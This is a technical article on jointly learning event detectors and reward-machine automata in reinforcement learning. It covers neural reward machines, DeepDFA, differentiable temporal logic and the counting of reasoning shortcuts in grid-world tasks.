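# Learning event detectors and task automata together from raw observations

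## Reward machines and the event detector they take for granted

In reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error, a reward machine is a small automaton that tracks the agent's progress through a multi-step task and determines its reward at each stage. It suits tasks where the right reward depends on what happened earlier. For example, a delivery robot should be rewarded at the office only if it fetched the coffee first. The automaton's input is a stream of symbols such as "at the door", which a separate function, the event detector, produces from raw observations such as camera images or coordinates. Usually a person writes both the automaton and the detector. Since about 2024, several groups have tried to learn the two together from recordings in which nobody has marked the events.

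### Rewards that depend on history

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The standard model, the Markov decision process, makes the strong assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Many algorithms rely on this assumption. For each pair of state and action, for instance, Q-learning keeps one estimate of the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action in that state, and a single estimate cannot be right for every history if the true value depends on the past.

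A reward that depends on the past is non-Markovian. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a grid-shaped office where the agent earns 1 for bringing coffee to a certain room without stepping on any decorations. Entering the room earns 1 if the agent has coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and the agent's position does not show whether it has coffee. One remedy is a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal memory at every step. It works on any kind of input, but *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) points out that it is a black box whose reasoning is hard to verify. A reward machine's memory has only a handful of possible values, and a person can inspect them.

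### The parts of a reward machine

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, write a reward machine as a tuple of seven parts, $(P, Q, R, q_0, \delta_t, \delta_r, L)$:

- $P$ is a finite set of symbols, the alphabet.
- $Q$ is a finite set of machine states, each of which records some amount of progress.
- $R$ is a finite set of reward values.
- $q_0$ is the machine state at the start of every episode.
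- $\delta_t: Q \times P \to Q$ is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and a symbol and returns the next machine state.
- $\delta_r: Q \to R$ is the reward function. It assigns a reward to each machine state.
- $L: S \to P$ is the event detector, where $S$ is the set of raw observations.

When the agent observes $s_t$, the detector produces the symbol $p_t = L(s_t)$, the machine moves to $q_t = \delta_t(q_{t-1}, p_t)$, and the agent receives $r_t = \delta_r(q_t)$. Without $L$, this is a Moore machine, a finite automaton with an output in each state. $L$ is the only part that takes observations as input. It is also called the labelling function or the symbol grounding function.

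Definitions differ a little. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' version, the detector takes a whole step (the old state, the action and the new state) as input and returns a set of symbols, since several things can be true at once. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, note that one symbol per step is enough when the symbols are mutually exclusive. Some versions also attach rewards to transitions instead of machine states, which can reduce the number of states slightly.

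### One episode, step by step

Umili and colleagues test their 2024 method in a small navigation world inspired by the video game Minecraft. Each grid cell is empty or contains a pickaxe, a gem, a door or lava, so the alphabet has five symbols. In the map version of the world, the agent observes its position as a pair $(x, y)$. In the image version, it observes a 64 by 64 pixel colour picture (12,288 numbers) of itself in the grid. One of the tasks is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door at least once, in any order. Lava does no harm here, and the gem is irrelevant. The machine's state has to record which of the three items the agent has visited, so the machine needs $2^3 = 8$ states.

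Suppose the pickaxe is at (1, 1), the door at (1, 3) and the lava at (3, 3), and that the reward is 1 on completing the task and 0 before that. An episode might go like this:

| Step | Raw observation | Symbol | Machine state (items visited) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | empty | none | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | pickaxe | pickaxe | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | empty | pickaxe | 0 |
| 4 | (1, 3) | door | pickaxe, door | 0 |
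| 5 | (2, 3) | empty | pickaxe, door | 0 |
| 6 | (3, 3) | lava | all three | 1 |

An agent that walked around the pickaxe and also reaches (2, 3) gets 0 for the same move onto the lava. No function of position and action can return both 1 and 0 for that move. The picture doesn't help either, because it shows where the agent is now but not which items it visited before.

Pairing the observation with the machine state fixes this. The pair of (2, 3) and "pickaxe, door" differs from the pair of (2, 3) and "door", and each pair has one reward for the move onto the lava. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that, in general, the environment and the reward machine together form an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are pairs $(s, q)$. If $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the environment's probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, then the pair $(s, q)$ moves to $(s', q')$ with that same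 probability when $q' = \delta_t(q, L(s'))$, and with probability 0 otherwise. Any policy earns the same expected return in either description, so an algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary Markov decision processes has the same guarantee here.

A known machine also speeds up learning. After each real step, the learner can work out what would have happened from every other non-terminal machine state and train on those imagined experiences as well (seven per step in the example, counting the real one). An agent that reaches the lava before finding the pickaxe still learns how to get there. All seven experiences depend on the symbol that $L$ outputs, so a wrong symbol corrupts all of them.

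Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a reward machine can express any reward that depends on the history only through a finite set of regular expressions (patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition). Because its memory is finite, a reward machine cannot express a reward that requires an unbounded count of visits to some cell. An ordinary Markovian reward needs only one machine state.

The single reward of 1 in the table is the simplest choice. Umili and colleagues' experiments use graded rewards that rise as the machine gets closer to its final state. With these rewards, the eight machine states in this task share four reward values, so the learner can infer from a reward how many of the three items the agent has visited but not which ones.

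### Writing the task as a formula

Drawing an automaton with eight states is tedious, so designers often write a formula in temporal logic instead. Two operators cover most of the tasks in this literature. F means "eventually", so F pickaxe is true of an episode if the agent stands on the pickaxe at some step. G means "globally", or always, so G ¬lava is true if the agent is never on lava. The task in the table is F pickaxe ∧ F lava ∧ F door. Nesting specifies order, so F(pickaxe ∧ F door) requires a visit to the door after the pickaxe.

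Any such formula over finite episodes translates automatically into an equivalent automaton. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, though Umili and colleagues remark in *DeepDFA* that it is often quite small in practice. Their 2026 version of the grid world mixes the operators by requiring the agent to visit the pickaxe and the gem in either order, then visit the door, and never touch the lava.

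"Lava" is only a name in the formula, which specifies how lava matters to the task but not what it looks like.

### What a person has to supply

So the designer must provide the alphabet, the automaton over it, and the detector. For the map version, the detector is a short lookup table: (1, 1) is the pickaxe, (1, 3) is the door, and so on. The image version has no such table, so someone usually trains a classifier on labelled pictures, again for each new environment. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) notes that hand-written detectors often rely on the environment's internal state, which an agent working from images or in the real world may not have. For example, *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) uses a hand-made machine for block-stacking tasks as a comparison, with an event that fires when the blocks are within 5 centimetres of their target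 positions. Detecting that event requires the exact location of every block at every moment, which the simulator provides but a camera pointed at a table does not.

Detection errors also persist. If the detector mistakes the empty cell at step 1 for the pickaxe, the machine moves to "pickaxe" and nothing later in the episode will move it back. The agent then goes to the door and the lava, and the machine reaches its final state, but the environment gives no reward.

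*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires a detector to preserve enough of the history for the sequence of symbols to determine the reward and the end of the episode. The detector need not name everything in the scene. However, one that gives the door and the lava the same symbol does not meet this condition. An agent that visits the pickaxe and then the door twice produces the same symbols as one that visits the pickaxe, the door and the lava, but only one of them has finished the task. No automaton over those symbols can tell the two agents apart, however many states it has.

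Foundation models can do some of this work. In Parac and Ardon's system, a large language model writes the symbols and the automaton from an English description of the task, and a vision-language model labels the images. Because those labels are sometimes wrong, the system keeps a probability distribution over machine states. This saves a lot of labour, but someone still has to describe the task, and Parac and Ardon use true labels for some of the trajectories to estimate the vision-language model's error rates.

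### Four versions of the problem

What remains to learn depends on what the designer already has.

If both the automaton and the detector are available, only the policy is missing, and the methods of Toro Icarte and colleagues apply directly.

If only the automaton is unknown, the learner sees sequences of symbols and looks for a machine that fits them. This is the most common setting in work on learning reward machines. Some papers, such as *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), let the detector make mistakes but still require one.

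If only the detector is unknown, the learner has the automaton and must work out which observations each of its symbols refers to. Neural reward machines do this by training a neural detector until the automaton's predicted rewards match the real ones, and *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) extends the idea to agents that face many temporal-logic tasks.

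If neither the event detector nor the automaton is given, the learner must decide how many symbols there are, which observations map to the same symbol, and how the automaton responds to each symbol. Learning both is much harder than learning either one alone, because when one is known, it constrains the other.

The evidence has to come from somewhere else, and researchers have used three kinds of signal: rewards, demonstrations and an expert's action choices. Rewards are the most direct. If the same move earns a reward of 1 in one episode and 0 in another, the learner needs memory to tell the two apart. Demonstrations are recordings of the task done properly, so they usually show what happens on the way to success but not what makes an attempt fail. An expert's action choices contain no rewards either, but they can show where memory matters, because an expert who acts differently in the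 same cell after two different histories must be at different stages of the task. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) used action choices, with the event labels already known.

### Who was first

Several papers claim to be the first to learn both the event detector and the automaton, or to differ from all earlier work in doing so. Comparing their settings makes these claims easier to judge.

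Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, make the most modest claim, which is to have a "novel algorithm" for learning reward machines without a given alphabet or detector. It uses exact optimisation over observed rewards to find "hidden triggers", the individual steps that change the machine state. Hyde and Santos credit Gaon and Brafman, and Christoffersen and colleagues, with earlier work on learning symbols from histories, though for automata that only accept or reject a history. At the end of 2024, Baert and colleagues said that their method, unlike previous ones, needs neither predefined symbols nor knowledge of the rewards; it works from video of demonstrations. Dewidar and Umili claim the first framework to learn automaton and detector simultaneously and end to end from raw sensory inputs and scalar rewards. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine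 Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, claim to be the first to do so "using only state-based traces", which in practice means an expert's choices after each history of states.

| Work | Signal | Raw observations | What the learner has in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyde and Santos | rewards | discrete states and actions | no alphabet, no detector |
| Baert and colleagues | demonstrations | video frames of simulated block tasks | clustering and matching thresholds tuned for each task |
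| Dewidar and Umili | rewards | $(x, y)$ positions or 64×64 images | the true number of symbols, and a chosen number of machine states |
| Shehab and colleagues | an expert's choices | cells of a 4×4 grid | the environment's transition probabilities and a cap on machine states |

Dewidar and Umili set aside Hyde and Santos's work as limited to discrete, finite domains. Their reason is wrong, because they read "ILP" in that paper as inductive logic programming, when it stands for integer linear programming, a general optimisation technique. The limitation still looks real, because Hyde and Santos's method compares steps whose state, action and next state match exactly, and exact matches would be very rare in noisy camera images. Dewidar and Umili claim to need no prior knowledge, but they gave their model the correct number of symbols, five, which they list as a limitation.

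The claim of Shehab and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the earlier work. Baert and colleagues had already learned a detector and a machine from frames alone, without rewards or labels, by grouping similar frames into subgoals. The newer paper adds a proof of how long histories must be before longer ones rule out no more candidates, and the clustering approach has no such proof. The newer paper also handles cyclic tasks, such as patrolling four rooms in order.

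## Learning the event detector from rewards when the automaton is known

A known automaton narrows down which symbol an observation can represent. If the agent moves onto a cell and the reward rises, only a few symbols could have caused it. Umili and colleagues use this constraint in their neural reward machine to train a detector without labelled images, by matching predicted rewards to real ones.

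An ordinary automaton makes this kind of training impossible. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the detector outputs a single symbol, a slight change in one weight usually has no effect, and occasionally it changes the symbol and sends the automaton to a different state. Neither result shows which direction reduces the error, so the neural reward machine replaces every definite choice with a probability.

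### From an observation to a predicted reward

The detector is a neural network with weights $\theta$. It has three fully connected layers for the map version of the grid world and is a convolutional network for the image version. Both networks end in a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the output $\tilde p_t$ holds one probability for each symbol in the alphabet $P$.

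The machine state becomes a vector too. $\tilde q_t$ holds one probability for each machine state, and it starts with 1 for the initial state and 0 for the rest. Each symbol $i$ has a transition matrix $M_i$, with a row for each current machine state and a column for each next one. When the designer knows the automaton, every row contains a single 1, in the column that the transition function picks out. Multiplying $\tilde q_{t-1}$ by $M_i$ gives the probabilities of the next machine states if the symbol is $i$. The model does this for every symbol and averages the results, weighting each by the detector's probability for that symbol. Finally, a reward matrix $M_R$, with a row for each machine state and a column for each reward value, converts machine-state probabilities into reward probabilities:

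$$\tilde p_t = L_\theta(s_t)$$

$$\tilde q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{|P|} \tilde p_t[i]\,\big(\tilde q_{t-1} M_i\big)$$

$$\tilde r_t = \tilde q_t M_R$$

Since the rewards come from a finite set, predicting them is a classification problem, and the usual loss for classification applies. This is the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \ln \tilde r_t[r_t]$$

Here $\tilde r_t[r_t]$ is the probability the model assigned to the reward the agent received at step $t$. Training updates only $\theta$, and the matrices stay fixed. Making the matrices trainable too gives the fully learnable version. If the detector puts all its probability on one symbol at every step, the equations reduce to an ordinary reward machine.

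### A two-state example

Consider a machine with the states "not done" and "done" and the symbols $a$ and $b$. Symbol $a$ moves the machine to "done", where it stays, and $b$ changes nothing:

$$M_a = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The reward is 0 in "not done" and 1 in "done", so the reward probabilities equal the machine-state probabilities. The state probabilities start at $(1, 0)$. At step 1 the detector assigns $a$ probability 0.7, and the new vector is $0.7 \cdot (0, 1) + 0.3 \cdot (1, 0) = (0.3, 0.7)$. At step 2 it assigns $a$ probability 0.2, and the vector becomes $0.2 \cdot (0, 1) + 0.8 \cdot (0.3, 0.7) = (0.24, 0.76)$.

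Now suppose the real rewards were 0 and then 1. The symbols must have been $b$ and then $a$, so the detector had them the wrong way round. The loss is $-\ln 0.3 - \ln 0.76 \approx 1.48$. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the detector's probabilities for $a$ at the two steps. The predicted probability of "done" after both is $1 - (1-x_1)(1-x_2)$, which gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1} = \frac{1}{1-x_1} - \frac{1-x_2}{1-(1-x_1)(1-x_2)} \approx 3.33 - 1.05 = 2.28$$

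$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2} = -\frac{1-x_1}{1-(1-x_1)(1-x_2)} \approx -0.39$$

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$. Both changes are correct, although nobody labelled either observation.

Larger automata work the same way. If $A_t = \sum_i \tilde p_t[i] M_i$ is the averaged transition matrix at step $t$, then $\tilde q_t = \tilde q_0 A_1 A_2 \cdots A_t$. Every reward depends on the detector's outputs at all steps up to that one, and the gradient of the loss backpropagates through the matrices to each of those outputs. Recurrent neural networks train in much the same way, since they also update their memory by multiplying vectors and matrices.

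The model makes an approximation by treating the detector's uncertainty at each step as independent. If an agent stays on one cell for two steps and the detector assigns a probability of 0.5 to $a$ each time, the model computes a probability of 0.75 for "done". The correct probability is 0.5, because the cell carries $a$ at both steps or at neither. The error vanishes as the detector's probabilities approach 0 or 1.

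### Training the policy and the detector in turns

In reinforcement learning, the agent has to collect its own training episodes. The designer fills in the matrices from the known task and starts the detector with random weights. Umili and colleagues train the agent with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how much reward will follow. The policy's input combines features of the current observation with $\tilde q_t$, which serves as its memory of progress.

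A2C updates the policy every five steps. Every 120 episodes, the detector trains for up to 100 passes over the recorded observations and rewards. A run lasts 10,000 episodes.

The detector and the policy depend on each other. At first the detector's labels are random, so the policy's record of its own progress is wrong. The policy also starts out random and rarely gets far through the task, so its episodes are poor training data for the detector. If the detector becomes correct, the agent is in the same position as one that had the true detector all along.

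This dependence limits the choice of learning algorithm. A2C learns from each batch of experience immediately and then discards it, while off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning commonly keep old steps in a buffer and reuse them. Umili and colleagues point out in *DeepDFA* that the machine states in such a buffer would come from an outdated detector. They also warn against training on imagined experiences from other machine states unless the detector is certain to be right. The method therefore does not yet get the extra learning speed that Toro Icarte and colleagues get from a known machine.

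### Rewards as training labels

If an agent must visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order, and receives a reward only on completing the task, seven of the eight machine states give a reward of 0. Umili and colleagues argue that failed episodes give the detector no feedback. A successful episode reveals only that its last observation showed one of the three items, not which one or where the agent found the other two.

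A failed episode gives some feedback, because it counts against a detector that finds all three items in it. But a detector that labels every observation "empty" predicts every failed episode perfectly, and early in training nearly all episodes fail.

Late rewards can also push the detector the wrong way. If the learner in the two-state example receives only the final reward of 1, the derivatives become about $-1.05$ for $x_1$ and $-0.39$ for $x_2$. Gradient descent then raises both probabilities and pushes harder at step 1, where the detector was already wrong. Other episodes can correct the mistake, such as one in which the agent makes the first observation and ends with no reward, but only if the agent happens to produce them.

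The remedy is reward shaping, or adding intermediate rewards to guide learning. The graded rewards described earlier do this because they depend on the distance in the automaton from the current machine state to the nearest final state. Designers often shape rewards this way to help the policy learn, and here these rewards also train the detector.

In the episode traced earlier, the agent receives five zeros and then a 1 if the reward comes only at the end. With shaping, the reward rises at (1, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 3) and stays level on the cells in between. The rises locate the three required items but don't show which item is which. A detector that swaps the door and the lava predicts the same rewards, so it is a reasoning shortcut, meaning a wrong detector that can't be ruled out from the rewards. Rewards are more informative when the task is ordered. If the agent must visit the pickaxe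 before the door, reaching the door first leaves the reward unchanged, so the rewards distinguish the two cells.

Shaping rewards by the distance to the goal requires the environment to track the true machine state at every step, which takes a working event detector. This requirement is easy to overlook in a simulator, which already has a detector because it stores the location of every item. The agent never receives the event labels, but the simulator uses them to compute the rewards. Outside a simulator, a person or a sensor would have to report progress at each stage, which is less work than labelling every image but much more than noting whether the agent succeeded.

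### Results in the grid world

Umili, Argenziano and colleagues published an early version of the model in *Visual Reward Machines* (2023), where they tested detector learning separately from policy learning. They generated 40 episodes, half of them successful, each with 30 images and a graded reward at every step. They trained only the detector, using 80% of the episodes. The task let the agent collect the pickaxe and the gem in either order, so the detector could not learn to tell them apart. The model could still predict the rewards of whole sequences, because confusing the two items does not affect those predictions. A convolutional network feeding an LSTM (a common recurrent network), trained without the automaton, reached only 40% accuracy on sequences and almost never predicted the two rarest rewards.

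The 2024 experiments added the full reinforcement-learning loop in both the map and the image versions of the world. The tasks fell into two classes of four formulas each. The tasks in one class required the agent to visit items, in some cases in a set order. The other class added cells that the agent must never enter. Umili and colleagues ran every method on every task with five random seeds and scaled the rewards so that the best possible total was 100. They compared three agents, all trained with A2C:

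- an agent with an LSTM as its memory, which learned from rewards alone;
- the neural reward machine, which also had the automaton;
- a standard reward machine, which had the automaton and the true detector.

The neural reward machine performed nearly as well as the standard one, especially in the map version. The LSTM agent did much worse and often settled early on a poor strategy, particularly in the tasks with forbidden cells.

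The comparison with the standard reward machine is more informative because it isolates the disadvantage of having to learn the detector. The LSTM agent had less information than the others, so its poor score mostly shows how much the automaton helps. Umili and colleagues found no other method that could use an automaton with unknown symbols on a single task. The nearest, by Kuo, Katz and Barbu in 2020, arranges a neural network in the shape of the formula, but it learns no readable symbols and helps only when an agent faces many tasks.

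The 2024 experiments measured reward, not the detector's accuracy. In several of these tasks, a detector could mix up two required items and still support a perfect policy, so a high reward is weak evidence that the labels are right.

The rerun in *DeepDFA* used ten seeds and also tested sparse rewards, which were positive for finishing the task, negative for making it impossible, and 0 otherwise. As before, with shaped rewards the standard reward machine always reached the maximum and the neural one came close.

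With sparse rewards, every method did worse. On the tasks without forbidden cells, even the agent with the true detector levelled off at around 70 to 80 and then declined. The neural reward machine ended lower, only slightly ahead of the LSTM agent. Umili and colleagues attribute this to the lack of feedback for the detector, which left the agent mostly unable to use the automaton.

On the tasks with forbidden cells, the standard and neural reward machines both ended with a total reward of about 0. Umili and colleagues count this among the settings where the neural version performs comparably. The result suggests that the detector learned to recognise forbidden cells, which are easier to identify because they bring an immediate penalty. But an agent that avoids the forbidden cells and never finishes the task also scores 0, so the equal scores are little evidence that the detector learned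 the other symbols.

### Classifying recorded sequences

The same two-layer model can classify existing sequences without an agent. *DeepDFA* puts a neural detector in front of a frozen automaton and trains the detector on one label per sequence, which records whether the automaton accepts it. The loss uses only the prediction at the last step.

In one experiment, Umili and colleagues used rules from Declare, a set of temporal-logic patterns for describing business processes. Each rule concerns two symbols, which appeared as handwritten zeros and ones from the MNIST dataset. They trained on every possible sequence of one to five symbols and tested on sequences of 10 and 15. Averaged over 20 rules, DeepDFA clearly beat LSTMs, other recurrent networks and Transformers. It also beat FuzzyDFA, an earlier method that runs an automaton on degrees of truth, and scored slightly above NeSyA, which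 also uses probabilities. For each method, Umili and colleagues kept the best seven of ten runs by training accuracy, so the averages exclude some failed runs.

A label on the last step works here because the training set contains all 62 sequences of one to five symbols over a two-symbol alphabet. These include single images, where the label can only concern that image. This reason does not carry over to an agent exploring at random, which gets no such collection of short, informative examples.

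Their other test used real video from CAVIAR, a dataset of scenes staged in a public space. At each frame, the system had to decide whether two people were meeting, moving together or doing neither. The automaton had one state for each of these three answers, and its rules used each person's activity (inactive, active, walking or running) and whether the two were close together. The detector learned to recognize the activities from the correct answer for each frame, while a fixed distance threshold determined closeness.

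DeepDFA reached an average F1 score, a measure that balances missed events against false alarms, of 0.85 on the test videos. NeSyA also scored 0.85 but varied more between runs. The best Transformer scored 0.78 with about ten times as many trainable weights, although the text of *DeepDFA* gives 0.75 as the highest score for purely neural models, which contradicts its own table. These figures deserve caution because the test set had only three videos, and each score comes from the best of three learning rates, chosen by performance on those same videos. At the other two learning rates, DeepDFA scored 0.53 and 0.73.

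The video test also exposed a scaling problem. DeepDFA's automaton reads one symbol per step. When several facts can be true at once, every combination needs its own symbol and transition matrix, so $n$ yes-or-no facts can require $2^n$ symbols. The nine facts in the video task would require 512 symbols. Umili and colleagues cut this to 32 by ruling out impossible combinations, such as walking and running at once. A domain with many independent facts would not allow that reduction.

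NeSyA avoids the enlarged alphabet by labelling transitions with logical conditions, but it must compute the probability of each condition at every step.

### Evaluating the formula without an automaton

Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Reason*, remove the automaton. Their method, $\partial$LTL$_f$, treats the detector's outputs as degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and uses them to compute the degree of truth of the whole temporal formula. This requires numerical versions of "and" and "or". Fuzzy logic has several, and they compared three.

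For instance, the formula F $a$ ("eventually $a$") from the two-state example, taken over two steps, means "$a$ at step 1 or $a$ at step 2". The detector's values for $a$ at these steps are 0.7 and 0.2.

- The Product version of "or" is $x + y - xy$, which gives 0.76. This matches the automaton's answer exactly.
- The Gödel version takes the larger value, 0.7. A change in the smaller value has no effect, so only one observation in the sequence receives any training signal.
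- The Łukasiewicz version is $\min(1, x + y)$, which gives 0.9. Once the sum passes 1, neither value receives any signal. The matching version of "and" is worse. Over $n$ steps it gives a signal only if the average value exceeds $(n-1)/n$, which for ten steps means above 0.9.

Product logic does not always agree with the probabilities. For example, it evaluates "$a$ and $a$" at 0.49 when $a$ has the value 0.7, because it treats the two mentions of $a$ as independent. Its advantage in training is that nearly every observation gets a signal.

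Andreoni and colleagues tested this on three parallel streams of images, with one yes-or-no label for each whole sequence. They joined one to four Declare rules into a single formula, and each rule added two kinds of image for the detector to distinguish. The table shows the percentage of individual images that the detector labelled correctly, averaged over two sets of rules, two image datasets and ten runs:

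| Version of the logic | 2 kinds of image | 4 kinds | 6 kinds | 8 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 99.9 | 97.7 | 93.3 | 89.2 |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9 | 64.0 | 49.2 | 37.6 |
| Gödel | 99.9 | 62.2 | 32.1 | 19.9 |

With eight kinds of image, the Gödel version labelled 19.9% of images correctly, against 12.5% for random guessing, but it classified 86.2% of whole sequences correctly. Sequence accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector has learned the right symbols. The Declare results for DeepDFA need the same caution because they are also sequence accuracies.

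Andreoni and colleagues then compared the Product version of $\partial$LTL$_f$ with NeSyA and FuzzyA, their name for FuzzyDFA. For FuzzyA, they used a modified implementation that did better than the original. The times below cover only the logical part of one pass through the training data and exclude the time taken to build the automaton.

| Test on MNIST, 8 kinds of image | Measure | $\partial$LTL$_f$ | FuzzyA | NeSyA |
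|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule set, 2 to 10 steps | images correct | 92.7% | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| | time | 0.05 s | 1.97 s | 5.08 s |
| Second rule set, 2 to 10 steps | images correct | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| | time | 0.07 s | 4.86 s | 10.38 s |
| Precedence rules, 200 steps | images correct | 95.6% | 92.2% | 95.0% |
| | time | 1.57 s | 23.84 s | 32.58 s |

On easier tests the three methods were about equally accurate, so the main gain is speed. The automaton grows quickly as rules are added, whereas the computation $\partial$LTL$_f$ needs grows with the length of the formula. An automaton must also process a sequence one step at a time, while $\partial$LTL$_f$ can evaluate "eventually" and "always" over all steps in one operation. The "until" operator still needs a loop over the steps, which probably explains much of the 1.57 seconds in the last test. With simpler rules that use only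 "eventually" and "always", a pass over 200-step sequences took 0.008 seconds.

The comparison did not include DeepDFA, but DeepDFA also steps through an automaton, so the argument about long sequences should apply to it. All the data were synthetic, and the formulas combined standard patterns without deep nesting.

$\partial$LTL$_f$ is also limited for reinforcement learning because it works backwards from the end of a finished sequence and returns a single degree of truth, without tracking a machine state along the way. The agent in a neural reward machine needs that state at every step as its memory of what it has already done.

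## Wrong event labels that still predict every reward

When the agent must visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order, a detector that swaps the door and the lava still predicts every reward, so more training can't correct the swap. If the automaton is known, a designer can list every such reasoning shortcut before training.

### Shortcuts as maps between symbols

Umili and colleagues describe a wrong detector by a map $\alpha: P \to P$ from the true symbol to the symbol the detector outputs. In the swap, $\alpha(\text{door}) = \text{lava}$, $\alpha(\text{lava}) = \text{door}$, and the other three symbols map to themselves. The correct detector corresponds to the identity, which maps every symbol to itself. To test any other map, run the automaton on the true symbols of an episode, run it again on the mapped symbols, and compare the rewards. A map that gives the same rewards at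 every step of every episode is a reasoning shortcut. The number of maps that pass is

$$\#RS(\phi, D) = \sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\big\{\phi(\alpha(x)) = \phi(x) \text{ for every } x \in D\big\}$$

$D$ is the set of episodes, each written as a sequence of true symbols, and $\phi(x)$ is the sequence of rewards the automaton outputs for $x$. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all maps from symbols to symbols, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With five symbols there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ maps, since each symbol can map to any of the five.

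The identity always passes, so the task has a shortcut if the count is above 1. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026), a survey by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, subtracts the identity, which moves the threshold to 0. Its text still gives 1, probably a leftover from the older formula. All the counts below include the identity.

The formula assumes that a detector gives every observation of a symbol the same label. A real network could label some empty cells correctly and others as gems, so there are usually many more wrong detectors than wrong maps. A network can also split its probability between symbols. Suppose the task requires visits to $a$ and $b$, and the detector gives each symbol a probability of 0.5 whenever the agent is on either item. After both visits, the neural reward machine assigns "done" a probability of only 0.5, because the other half goes to cases where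 the agent visited the same item twice. Training therefore penalises this split, but not a split between two items that the task ignores.

The automaton stays fixed. If the learner could change it too, a wrong automaton could compensate for a wrong map.

### Thin data and ambiguous tasks

Some wrong maps fit $D$ only because it contains too few episodes to rule them out. Marconato and colleagues give a toy example in which a network sees pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The training set contains a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Adding a pair of fives with the sum 10, and a 3 and a 5 with the sum 8, rules out every wrong reading. The pair of fives forces the network to read 5 correctly, the sums 9 and 8 then determine 4 and 3, and the sum 5 determines 2.

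Other wrong maps still predict every reward no matter how much data is collected. In the survey's driving example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two always makes the right decision, even if it is trained on every combination of lights and pedestrians. Umili and colleagues call a map an unremovable reasoning shortcut if it predicts the right rewards for every possible sequence of symbols, of any length. Whether such maps exist depends only on the automaton and its rewards.

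A shortcut that comes from limited data can fail when the agent does something new, leaving the agent with a wrong record of its progress. An unremovable shortcut does no harm on the task the agent trained on, because whatever the agent does, the machine state it reaches by reading the wrong symbols predicts the same rewards as the true state. A policy that uses this state as its memory can therefore do as well as one with correct labels.

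Wrong labels cause harm when someone reads them or reuses the detector. Marconato and colleagues give the car a new rule that lets it proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians on the street. If the detector reports pedestrians as red lights, the car now drives on in an emergency even when people are in the road.

### Counting the maps by hand

In one example, exactly one of five symbols, $a$ to $e$, is true at each step, and the reward shows how far the current machine state is from the goal.

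In the task F a ∧ F b, which Umili and colleagues call Visit(a, b), the distance is 2 at the start, 1 after either item and 0 after both. At the start, $a$ and $b$ raise the reward and the other symbols don't. A map that passes must therefore send $a$ and $b$ to $a$ or $b$, and $c$, $d$ and $e$ to $c$, $d$ or $e$. It can't send $a$ and $b$ to the same symbol, because an agent that had visited both items would seem to have visited only one. So it either keeps $a$ and $b$ or swaps them. The other three symbols have three options each, so $2 \times 3^3 = 54$ maps pass.

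The order of the items matters in F(a ∧ F b), or "a then b". Only $a$ raises the reward at the start, so $a$ must map to $a$. After that, only $b$ finishes the task, so $b$ must map to $b$. The 27 combinations for the other symbols are still possible.

Visit(a, b, c) allows 24 maps, because the required items can be rearranged in six ways and there are $2^2 = 4$ combinations for $d$ and $e$. In "a then b, and c", both $a$ and $c$ raise the reward at the start, but $b$ raises it further only after $a$. This distinguishes $a$ from $c$, so only the 4 combinations for $d$ and $e$ remain.

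A forbidden item is easy to identify when there is only one, because no other symbol makes the task impossible. If there are two, a map can swap or merge them without changing the predicted rewards.

| Task | Formula | Maps that pass | Of these, maps that keep the machine state correct | Symbols the rewards identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit(a, b) | F a ∧ F b | 54 | 27 | none |
| Visit(a, b, c) | F a ∧ F b ∧ F c | 24 | 4 | none |
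| a then b | F(a ∧ F b) | 27 | 27 | a, b |
| a then b, and c | F(a ∧ F b) ∧ F c | 4 | 4 | a, b, c |
| Visit(a, b), never c | F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c | 8 | 4 | c |
| Visit(a, b), never c or d | F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c ∧ G ¬d | 8 | 4 | e |
| a then b, never c | F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c | 4 | 4 | a, b, c |
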